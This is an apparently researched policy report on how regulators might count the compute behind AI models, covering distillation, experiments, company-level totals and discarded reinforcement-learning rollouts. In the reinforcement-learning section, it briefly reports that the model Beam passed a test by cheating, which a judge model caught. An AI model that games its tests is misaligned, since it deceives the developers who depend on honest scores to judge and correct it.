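| Work | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private data that other models could use | Counts, with rejected samples | Does not count |
| Self-play that depends on the current model | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Running a teacher that supplies probabilities | Probably counts | Counts |
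| Training a teacher that stays fixed | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training a helper that learns together with the model | Does not count | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

Erben and colleagues have generative adversarial networks in mind when they discuss helpers that learn together with the main model. In these, one network produces images and another tries to detect the fakes, so each improves the other. Their reasoning also seems to cover a value function that learns during reinforcement learning. For such helpers, their test reflects the source of the model's ability more closely than the Commission's list does.

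Erben and colleagues' test conflicts with the law on synthetic data. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the compute to be counted, and they acknowledge that this limits their recommendation. They also suggest that providers need not track minor techniques in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. If a provider left these techniques out of the count altogether, a model with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported at 9.7 × 10^24.

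### The case for counting contributions

The best reason to count more than parameter updates is that a developer can put much of a model's ability into its data. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on it. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63% with similar techniques.

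Counting only the small model's updates would include the 2% and leave out the compute that produced the data. If regulators ignored data generation, a developer could also move compute from training into writing and filtering examples, and its counted total would fall while the model improved. A rule that counts all compute that contributed to capability closes part of that gap. Unlike a fixed list of techniques, it also applies to methods nobody has invented yet.

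The same example shows the limits of the Commission's version. The small models learned from data written by larger models, whose ability came from their own training, which the annex excludes. Counting the forward passes measures how much compute went into generating the data, but not how capable the larger models were. Two small models could therefore have equal totals even if one learned from a far more capable model.

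The rule also requires records that a provider would not otherwise keep. The weights, the final dataset and the checkpoints contain no trace of the samples that a filter rejected. A provider therefore has to log the number of tokens generated before filtering and the size of the model that generated them. If it buys data, it has to get those figures from the seller or estimate them.

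## Counting the whole development project

A provider can log every rejected sample, as the Commission asks, and still leave out its failed experiments and the training of its teacher models. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue for the widest of the five rules, which includes both, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Under their first principle, all compute used to develop a system counts by default, and a developer may subtract only what an exemption covers.

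As with a hardware count, a developer can't lower its total by calling an abandoned stretch of training an experiment, unless that label matches an exemption. Casper, Bailey and Schreier want a standard that is hard to game, doesn't discourage companies from reducing risks, and works the same way across companies and jurisdictions.

### Two exemptions and an itemised report

The first exemption covers openly available resources. A developer that trains on a public dataset doesn't have to find out how much compute went into making it, which it usually couldn't do anyway. The exemption becomes very generous if it includes open weights. Suppose a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The Commission would add the two figures and get 1.1 × 10^25, which is above its threshold. With open weights exempt, the total would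 be only 2 × 10^24, although the new model may well be more capable than the original. If the exemption also covered a company's own releases, the company could publish an intermediate model to exclude its compute from the total. A regulator could prevent that by exempting only resources that somebody else made.

The second exemption is for work that serves purely to reduce risk. If such work counted, a company just below a threshold would have a reason to do less of it. This work can take little compute. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, took only about 0.25% as much as one training run. The exemption is harder to apply when the same computation has two purposes. A reward model that scores answers for both accuracy and safety makes the trained model more useful as well as less dangerous, so its compute is not purely for risk reduction, and splitting it in half would be arbitrary.

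Casper, Bailey and Schreier also ask for an itemised report instead of a single number. If pre-training, data generation, teachers, experiments and exempt work are listed separately, a regulator that disagrees with one exemption can add that item back. It could also calculate the narrower totals from the same report. This only works if companies categorise compute in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws a comparison with financial accounting, where shared standards let investors compare companies' accounts. No such standard exists for compute, which makes it hard to audit.

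### What lies upstream of a model

An earlier version of the paper's principle counted even branches that were not upstream of the final model. The July 2025 version counts only work "upstream of the final AI system", but the paper still criticises the Frontier Model Forum for leaving out discarded branches. Whether these two positions are compatible depends on what "upstream" means.

In a hypothetical project, a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP on small experiments and then 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model to a halfway checkpoint. From that checkpoint it trains two branches on different data, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and releases the better one. After the release, it uses another 10^24 FLOP on a variant that it soon cancels.

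| Meaning of the rule | Work included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream through the weights | First half and winning branch | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Upstream through weights or decisions | The above, the experiments and the losing branch | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| No upstream limit | Everything, including the cancelled variant | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

If "upstream" refers only to the weights, the losing branch is not counted and the criticism of the Forum makes little sense. The text is consistent if "upstream" also covers branches whose results influenced what the company did next. The losing branch then counts, because the company had to train it to learn that the other was better. The cancelled variant came too late to influence the released model, so leaving it out improves on the earlier text.

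Influence is difficult to prove, though. Staff remember failed experiments for years, and a developer could claim that it learned nothing from one that used a lot of compute. A workable rule would treat an experiment as having influenced the model if it finished before the final weights did and tested something relevant to them, unless the developer could show why it shouldn't be counted.

### How distillation hides compute

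In distillation, a student model can be trained on a teacher model's written answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were likely. Training on either can let the student reach a given level of ability with much less training of its own.

Epoch AI examined the problem in its analysis of compute-based policy, which it wrote with authors from a policy newsletter at Google DeepMind, a developer of the kind of model such policies cover. The analysis identifies three places where distillation uses compute: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. For a student that learns from a teacher's probabilities over an existing text, the total is roughly

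C = 6P_S D + 2P_T D + C_T

where P_S and P_T are the active parameters of the student and the teacher, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and C_T is the compute that trained the teacher. The middle term is the teacher's forward passes.

For example, a student model might have 20 billion active parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, while its teacher has 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

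| Work | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Running the teacher | 4.0 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Training the teacher | 1.8 × 10^25 | 78% |

Counting only the student's updates covers a twentieth of the work. The Commission's rule probably also counts the teacher's forward passes, which brings the total to 5.2 × 10^24, still well under the threshold. Only the widest rule puts the total over the threshold, at 2.3 × 10^25.

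Real cases can be as lopsided. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute BERT needed. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI notes that distillation is becoming standard at leading companies because small models are faster and cheaper to run, so people increasingly use models whose own training compute is a poor guide to the total compute behind them.

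In its technical report on the V3 model (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes the training of a model in the company's R1 series, which generated some of the data V3 used to learn to reason. Some people nevertheless quoted the figure as the cost of developing V3, and so compared one run with other companies' entire budgets.

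Counting all of the teacher's training compute can overstate the compute used to develop a model. According to Epoch AI, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding all of that to phi-4's total would put phi-4 above the EU's threshold even at the low end of the range, and the same would be true of every other small model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

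One compromise is to count a teacher model's training compute in full only when the same company trained the student, and to report outside teachers by name. This would include the compute of a large unreleased model that a developer builds mainly to train smaller ones. It would miss most of the compute behind a student that learned from a competitor's model, but a regulator who saw the teacher's name would at least know not to rely on the total.

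### How much of the work goes into the final run

For most companies, the only evidence on experiments and failed runs is in dollars. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training, for an estimate of $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

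It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from around the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. The total was about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million.

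The exact share is uncertain, but the conclusion that final runs were a minority of R&D spending is fairly robust. Even if every input for GPT-4.5 were at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, under a quarter of the $5 billion spent on R&D. If OpenAI's research figure needed no adjustment for amortisation, R&D spending would fall to $4 billion and the final runs' share would rise only to about 12%. A larger risk is that the investor documents were wrong, since they included projections for the last quarter of the year.

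Two Chinese companies later disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. They matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later, because companies pay for training months before a release.

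| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Share of FLOP if other work ran at half the utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% |

The last column is a calculation from their figures and not a measurement. Denain and Wu warn that a dollar spent on research may buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and engineers stop to debug. If the final runs' share of the money is f, and other work achieves a fraction q of their utilisation at the same price per chip, their share of the FLOP is

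f / (f + q(1 − f))

Halving the assumed utilisation of the other work roughly doubles the final runs' share for OpenAI and Z.ai, but leaves them a minority. For final runs to make up half of OpenAI's FLOP, they would need to use chips 9.4 times as efficiently as the other work. For MiniMax, the factor would be 3.4, which is less far-fetched. The correction could also lower the final runs' share, because a final run with a lot of reinforcement learning uses its chips inefficiently too.

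The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai depend on utilisation in another way. Denain and Wu started from the FLOP of each released model, assumed that pre-training reached 15 to 35% of the chips' peak speed, and converted the resulting hours into dollars. A run at 15% costs more than twice as much as the same run at 35%. Beam's pre-training averaged 13% over the whole time the cluster was reserved. If MiniMax and Z.ai achieved no higher utilisation, their final runs cost more than Denain and Wu's central estimates and took a larger share of the budget.

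Other gaps each affect only one company. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the estimated cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which has a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, although the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them. Z.ai's disclosure covers fees for outside computing services but not research on its own hardware, so its true R&D spending was probably higher and the final runs' share lower.

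None of this shows how much work failed. The rest of an R&D budget includes successful experiments, basic research, synthetic data that went into a released model, and models that the company never released. Calling 90% of OpenAI's spending "discarded compute" would be wrong because part of it paid for idle chips and part for work that went into the released models.

More recent figures are larger but less informative about final runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use of Claude. The same category came to about $1.2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads"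 and does not disclose how it divides the cost, so the share spent on final runs is unknown.

### Shared research, company size and model families

Casper, Bailey and Schreier acknowledge that it is unclear how to count research that helps several models. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on research that benefits three models, whose final runs take 6 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 10^24 FLOP. Adding all the research compute to each model gives totals of 1.1 × 10^25, 8 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24. Dividing the research compute in proportion to the final runs gives totals of 9 × 10^24, 4.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^24. The largest model exceeds the EU's threshold only under the first method.

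Businesses routinely divide shared costs, as OpenAI did when it spread its research compute over several years. An allocation rule is therefore possible, but a developer can influence the result. If the company in the example trains a fourth model with 10^25 FLOP, the proportional method moves half of the research compute to the new model and lowers the totals of the other three, although those models have not changed. Adding all of the research compute to every model it benefited prevents this, but raises every model's total.

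Company size is a more serious difficulty. Large developers run more experiments than small ones, so the widest rule can give very different totals for two equally capable models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is also growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A threshold for whole-project compute that covered only exceptional projects this year might therefore cover routine ones soon afterwards.

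A small company can also use what a large one learned by reading its papers, analysing its models' behaviour, or training on their outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. A company that avoids dead ends this way reports less compute for the same result. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, while Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds generally.

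Supporters of the wide count can answer that the size of a research programme is relevant in itself, because a company that runs thousands of experiments is more likely to find something new and dangerous than one that copies known methods. They can also cite the title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Judged by training compute, GPT-5 looks like a step back from GPT-4.5, and a narrow count leaves out the research that made GPT-5 better with less compute. This is a good reason to want a figure for research compute but a weaker reason to add it to a model's total, since nobody has shown that a FLOP spent on experiments predicts capability as well as a FLOP of pre-training does.

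Adding up the totals for models that share a base counts the base more than once, a problem that also affects retained totals. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes five variants from it, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP for each. Each variant has a total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the five totals add up to 4.25 × 10^25, but the chips executed only 1.05 × 10^25. The total for a single variant should still include the whole base, because that variant needed all of it. Denain and Wu count a shared base model only once because they want to compare training with a company's overall spending.

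Under the widest rule, however, one variant's compute can also count toward another's total. If the developer made the variants one after another and learned from each, the first four informed its decisions about the fifth, so their compute counts toward the fifth. The fifth variant's total is then 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold, while an identical variant made first would not exceed it. Reporting the family as a unit removes the dependence on order, but the developer and the regulator then have to agree on where one family ends and the next begins.

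### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Most of these problems come from trying to assign compute to a particular model. A regulator could instead add up all the compute a company uses for AI development in a year and impose duties on the company. The regulator would not have to divide shared research between models, would count a shared base model only once, and would count a teacher model even if the company never released it. Epoch AI mentions regulating organisations as one way to avoid depending on precise definitions of compute, along with rules for particular applications and better evaluations of what models can do.

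The total might also be easier to obtain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of computing providers in regulation, points out that a customer's total use is an upper bound for any single job the customer ran. A provider can calculate this total without knowing what the chips were doing. Few customers rent enough capacity to train a leading model, so a provider could find the relevant ones quickly. If a company rents from several providers, the bound holds only if someone adds up their figures.

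Thresholds for a company's total compute would have to differ from those for a single model. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would buy 70 million hours on chips as fast as the H100. Even if those chips averaged 5% of their peak speed, they would execute 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a single model. OpenAI's $5 billion would buy about 35 times as much. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP per company would therefore cover even one of the smaller developers in Denain and Wu's comparison. A higher threshold would have to rise with spending, or it would soon cover many more companies.

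A company-wide count also brings back a classification problem, because the same chips serve customers and do research. Generating a rollout and answering a paying customer's question both consist of forward passes, and a customer's interaction can later become training data. Counting all compute would put duties on a company with a popular chatbot and little research. Counting only development would require the company to separate it from serving customers, and Anthropic doesn't disclose in its filing how it does that.

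A company's total compute also does not identify which model needs attention. A small firm that distils a dangerous ability from someone else's model would stay below any company threshold, while a large firm would exceed it even in a year when it released nothing new. Company-level duties therefore suit risks that come from the whole organisation, such as weak security around unreleased models, but testing for dangerous abilities still requires a way to select which model to test. Some laws already combine a compute threshold for the model with a revenue or cost threshold for its developer, which accounts for the company's size without counting its total FLOP.

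## How much reinforcement learning generates and discards

In pre-training, crashes usually waste a few per cent of the executed work, and full recomputation adds at most a third. The five rules' totals can differ much more in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write the text it learns from, and the updates may use only a small part of that text. In one run published in 2026, generating rollouts took an estimated 89% of the FLOP, so a rule that counted only the updates would include about 11% of the run's computation.

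### One iteration

Most of the runs described here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. In each iteration, the model attempts every task in a batch several times. For example, 20 tasks with 16 attempts each produce 320 rollouts. A checker scores each rollout, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The program then subtracts the average score of a task's 16 rollouts from each rollout's score to get that rollout's advantage. If 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

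A failed rollout is not necessarily discarded. For example, when Reflection AI's judge model detected that Beam had passed a test by cheating, the program scored the attempt as a failure and could still learn from it.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the scores give the update no direction. Many programs drop such a group before the update to save the arithmetic. (If the update also penalises drift from a reference model, an identical group can still move the weights slightly.)

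How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts get the same score is

p^n + (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with identical scores | Groups of 16 with identical scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% |

The same figures apply to success rates of 80%, 95% and 99%, so very easy tasks waste as much generation as very hard ones. Larger groups are less likely to have identical scores, but each group that does wastes more rollouts.

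Developers try to avoid this by choosing tasks of moderate difficulty. Reflection AI started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, partly by removing those that Beam nearly always solved or nearly always failed. However, measuring difficulty usually takes rollouts. Screening can save compute overall, but some of the discarded generation then happens before the run starts, so a count of the run's own FLOP would miss it.

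### The formula and its variants

The compute for reinforcement learning is roughly

C = 2PG + 6PT + 2PF

where P is the number of active parameters, G is the number of tokens the model processes while generating rollouts, T is the number it trains on, and F is the number that a reference model of the same size scores. A separate judge or reward model adds two FLOP per parameter of its own for every token it processes.

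If the developer keeps every rollout and uses no reference model, G equals T and the total is 8PG. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) both use this multiplier of eight. The second paper also adds six FLOP per parameter for each token of pre-training and mid-training. If a reference model also scores every rollout, the multiplier is ten, as in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues.

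Without a reference model, generation accounts for G/(G + 3T) of the total compute. This share is 25% when the developer trains on all the generated tokens, 50% when it trains on a third of them, and 77% when it trains on a tenth.

Papers differ in what they include in G. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) includes only the tokens the model writes in its generation count, but includes both the prompt and the answer in its training count. The generation count therefore leaves out the forward pass over the prompt before the model starts to write. This omission is small for a short mathematics problem but can be very large for an agent that reads long files.

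Answers from another model raise a similar problem. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* counts eight FLOP per parameter and token for a rollout by the model being trained, but six for an existing answer by an expert model, because the developer doesn't have to generate it. This leaves out the compute the expert model used to write the answer. The omission is reasonable when comparing two training methods that use the same dataset, but a count of the whole project would include that compute if the developer had the expert model write the answers.

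The definition of P can matter as much as the number of tokens. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares models with 5.1 to 30.7 billion total parameters. An update step for the largest takes 6.0 times as much compute as one for the smallest if P is total parameters. The ratio rises to 13.3 if P is "effective" parameters, of which the smallest model has only about 2.3 billion. The paper gives these ratios as estimates because it did not measure chip time for each model.

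Researchers comparing methods also have to choose which part of the formula to hold equal. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) tests a method that trains on old rollouts again, which can make T larger than G. The paper compares methods at equal "learner" FLOP, which cover only the updates. It calls this choice conservative because its method also generates fewer tokens and would compare even better if generation were counted. If a method generated more tokens than its rival, the same comparison would leave out the extra compute.

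### Rejection sampling

Developers also use rejection sampling, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly until one answer is correct. If that takes R attempts of D tokens each, generation costs 2RPD. Training once on the accepted answer costs 6PD, so the total is

C = (2R + 6)PD

If the model succeeds once in 512 attempts, generation takes more than 99% of the FLOP.

Rejection sampling discards more information than GRPO because the developer throws away every failed attempt, even when there is a successful one to compare it with. The European Commission's example of 100 samples implies that all R attempts count towards cumulative compute if the data stay private.

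In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) study problems that the model almost never solves, even in 512 attempts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all the rollouts in a group for such a problem usually fail, and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore used rejection sampling to find one correct answer per problem. They then gave the model the opening part of that answer and trained it with reinforcement learning to complete the rest.

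On hard training problems, this method reached the same score with half the compute of the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the correct answers first. Setlur and colleagues counted the compute used for the initial rejection sampling, and leaving it out would have overstated the reduction in compute.

They also point out that the correct answers could come from earlier training runs. A developer may therefore drop a rollout from one run and use it in another a year later, which would change whether it counts as discarded. A project-wide count would include the compute used to generate the rollout from the start, while a count of retained work would add it only when the rollout was used in an update.

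### Where 89% comes from

The most detailed measurement is in *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which describes training Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8.19 billion parameters, to handle customer service for an online shop. The model talks to a customer simulated by another language model and uses software tools to look up or change orders. A rollout can take up to 100 turns.

The run had 50 batches of 20 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, or 16,000 rollouts in total. These figures are averages over three repetitions:

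| Work | Tokens | FLOP per parameter and token | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2.49 billion | 2 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 89% |
| Training | 0.108 billion | 6 | 5.3 × 10^18 | 11% |

The model processed 23 times as many tokens during generation as during training. Part of the difference arose because the program dropped every group whose rollouts all had the same score, which left between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in a batch. Even if only eight had remained every time, dropping groups would explain a factor of 2.5, so at least another factor of nine must come from something else.

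Repeated reading probably explains the high token count during generation. Gill and colleagues count both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, and the model receives the whole conversation so far at each turn. Suppose a conversation has 30 turns, each of which adds 300 tokens. The finished transcript has 9,000 tokens, and an update processes it once. During generation, the model processes 300 tokens in the first turn, 600 in the second, and so on up to 9,000 in the last, for a total of 139,500. That is 15.5 times the length of the transcript and close to the measured average of about 156,000 tokens per rollout.

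The chips may have done less arithmetic than this, because inference software can store the intermediate values for earlier turns and process only the new text. Gill and colleagues do not separate reading from writing or say how much of the conversation the software recomputed. If the software had cached everything, each rollout would have needed roughly one forward pass over its transcript. Generation would then have taken between 25% and 45% of the total instead of 89%, assuming that dropped rollouts were about as long as kept ones.

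The estimate for training is also too high, because Gill and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The backward pass still carries the error through the frozen weights but doesn't calculate how each of them should change, so an update takes about four FLOP per parameter and token instead of six. With that correction and no caching, training's share falls from 11% to about 8%.

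The 89% share therefore applies best to an agent that rereads its conversation at every turn. It would be a poor guide to a model that answers mathematics problems in a single turn, because that model has no earlier conversation to reread. It also excludes the forward passes that another model ran to generate the simulated customer's replies.

To reduce the compute used for rollouts, Gill and colleagues built a small model that predicts whether a rollout will succeed, and ended rollouts early when the confidence of its prediction was high enough. One version cut the generated tokens by half, from 2.49 to 1.25 billion, and the total FLOP by 47%, even after adding a generous allowance for running the predictor. The program used the predicted result as the score for each shortened rollout, so it could still train on it.

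### Beam's campaign and late rollouts

Beam's reinforcement learning was far larger. Reflection AI used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million rollouts. The rollout total includes trial runs and the distillation that merged Beam's two specialised versions. The twelve main production jobs generated just over 80 million of them. At full capacity, 8,576 chips generated text and 1,920 updated the weights.

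The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but around 2% took more than an hour, and in one in five training steps, at least one rollout took more than six hours. If every step had waited for its slowest rollout, thousands of chips would have sat idle.

Reflection AI avoided this with asynchronous training, in which the model keeps generating rollouts while other chips update the weights. This reduces idle time but makes rollouts stale, because an older version of the model wrote part or all of them. The tokens Beam trained on were five versions old on average. Stale text is less useful because it reflects what an earlier model would have done, and very stale text can make training unstable.

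A developer can set a maximum age and drop any rollout that exceeds it. Generating each dropped token used two FLOP per parameter but contributed nothing to an update, as with tokens in a group with identical scores. Reflection AI instead limited how many rollouts could start and how many could wait for an update, which kept the average age down without a hard maximum. Rollouts already in progress continued with the new weights, so several versions of Beam could generate different parts of the same rollout.

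The company discarded any rollout that missed its deadline, and deadlines varied by task. It kept a group of rollouts only if enough of them had finished, so a few slow rollouts could cause it to discard completed ones.

Rollouts that miss a deadline can account for a much larger share of the work than of the number of rollouts. If 2% of rollouts miss the deadline, and each has used ten times as many tokens as a typical finished one, they account for 17% of the generated tokens. A rollout's running time is only a rough guide to how many tokens it used, though, because a slow rollout may have spent most of an hour waiting for a software test to finish.

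Frequent weight updates add more work. Beam's software normally cached the earlier turns of a conversation, but after an update, it recomputed all of them with the new weights on the next turn. With 23.4 billion active parameters, reprocessing 50,000 tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP, which is 100 times as much as generating a 500-token reply. Unlike ordinary recomputation, this produces different values, so a rule that excludes recomputation doesn't clearly exclude this work, although a developer might also call it recomputation.

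Breakdowns also mostly affect generation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its large open model, attributes 56% of software failures in reinforcement learning to the programs that generate text and 36% to tools and the isolated environments in which they run. Nvidia also considerably reduced idle time at start-up. For example, the time needed to compile the program fell from 38.8 minutes to 0.4.

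Distillation avoids one source of waste. The stage that merged Beam's specialised versions used 512 tasks per step, with eight rollouts per task, and dropped no groups for having identical scores because the student learned from a teacher's probabilities instead of scores. When the teacher is as large as the student, training again takes about ten FLOP per parameter per token, because the teacher replaces the reference model.

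### The share of total training compute

Judging by chip time, reinforcement learning was a large part of Beam's training, but its FLOP count is less certain. The campaign's chips could have executed at most 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in four weeks, assuming the same peak speed as for pre-training. Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula, so reinforcement learning matched pre-training if the chips averaged 6% of their peak. That is possible but far from certain, because chips that generate text one token at a time are idle much of the time while data loads from memory.

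At eight FLOP per parameter per token, 100 million rollouts would use as much compute as pre-training if they averaged about 176,000 tokens each. Rollouts on Beam's long software tasks may have reached that length, especially counting repeated reading, but those on short mathematics problems would not have.

Shen and colleagues trained their chess models with many combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning to find which division of a given amount of compute let the models solve the most puzzles on the first attempt. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% of a small amount of compute to 32% of a large amount. Early on, extra pre-training helped more because the model was too weak to learn much from its own attempts, but the benefit of further pre-training later shrank.

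The trend is more informative than the percentages. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers to predict results for ordinary language models, because chess moves are easy to check exactly and their largest model had only a billion parameters. Their estimate also assumes that the model trains on every rollout it generates. A developer that discards many groups of rollouts would have to generate more of them for the same number of updates, so reinforcement learning would take a larger share of its compute.

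Reinforcement learning's share of training compute also depends on which stages are counted. In one recipe in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, reinforcement learning used 1.2 × 10^19 of 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or a third. That total covers only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and including the model's original pre-training would make the share far smaller. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* avoids the ambiguity by plotting its results twice, once against all training compute and once with pre-training subtracted.

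### Three totals for one run

Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and processes 10^13 tokens while generating rollouts. The developer discards half of the rollouts and trains once on the rest, without a reference model.

| Work included | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the kept rollouts | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the kept rollouts | 1 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
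| Generating the dropped rollouts | 1 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |

The narrowest rule applies 6PD to the training tokens and gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the rollouts behind the updates brings the total to 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is also the natural total for retained work, since those rollouts affected the final weights.

A hardware count gives at least 5 × 10^24, because it includes the arithmetic the chips did for dropped rollouts as well as kept ones. If the program recomputed the whole forward pass during updates, as Beam's did, the hardware total rises to 6 × 10^24. A project-wide count adds trial runs, task screening and the training of any judge model to the hardware total.

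The European Commission's rule for cumulative compute should also give 5 × 10^24, because dropped groups resemble rejected samples. A provider that instead treated each dropped group as a failed experiment would get a total one-fifth lower.

The gap between total compute and the compute used for updates grows quickly as a developer keeps a smaller share of the tokens it generates. If it kept only a tenth of the same 10^13 tokens, the updates would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generation would still take 2 × 10^24, for a total of 2.6 × 10^24. That is more than four times the compute used for the updates alone. Readers can calculate both figures only if the developer reports generated tokens as well as trained tokens.

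## Whether discarded work makes a model more capable

Whether to count a dropped rollout in a model's training compute depends partly on whether generating it made the model better. The same applies to lost steps, failed runs and abandoned branches. The Frontier Model Forum and its critics Casper, Bailey and Schreier disagree about abandoned branches because they define "contributing" differently.

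### Two tests of contribution

Under a test of physical causation, work counts only if its result enters a parameter update that is part of the final model, either directly or through text the model trained on. Erben and colleagues come close to this test when they count compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. They exclude discarded branches because they see that work as advancing the field in general, much as earlier research does.

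Under a counterfactual test, discarded work contributes to a model's capability only if the developer, given what it knew beforehand, could not have reached the same weights without it. The European Commission reasons this way about rejected samples, but relies on something like physical causation when it excludes failed experiments.

Suppose a developer trains two branches from the same checkpoint and releases the better one. The released weights include none of the losing branch's training, but that branch gave the developer a choice. A developer that trained only one branch might have picked the better one by luck, so it makes more sense to compare averages. If the branches score 60 and 64 points on a benchmark, training only one of them, chosen at random, would give 62 on average, two points less than training both and releasing the better one.

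The result of the counterfactual test depends on the developer's experience. A newcomer might learn from a failed run to lower the learning rate, while an expert team would learn nothing from the same run, so two identical models could have different compute totals. The test can also exclude too much compute. If two failed runs revealed the same mistake, the developer could have skipped either one but not both, yet a regulator that tested them one at a time would exclude both.

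### Steps lost to a hardware fault

After a hardware fault, the chips repeat the lost steps on the same data, and the first attempt has no effect on the weights. Without the fault, the first attempt alone would have produced practically the same weights. By both tests, therefore, the lost steps add no capability beyond what the repeated steps provide.

Engineers may learn something from the failure, for example that a network card is unreliable. That can make the rest of the run faster, but it doesn't change what the model learns from each step.

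### Rollbacks after a loss spike

Google saw about 20 loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the training loss, while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model described in 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, Google's engineers responded to a spike by returning to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the data that had triggered it. They also trained on the same data from a different checkpoint and saw no spike, so the data alone was not the cause.

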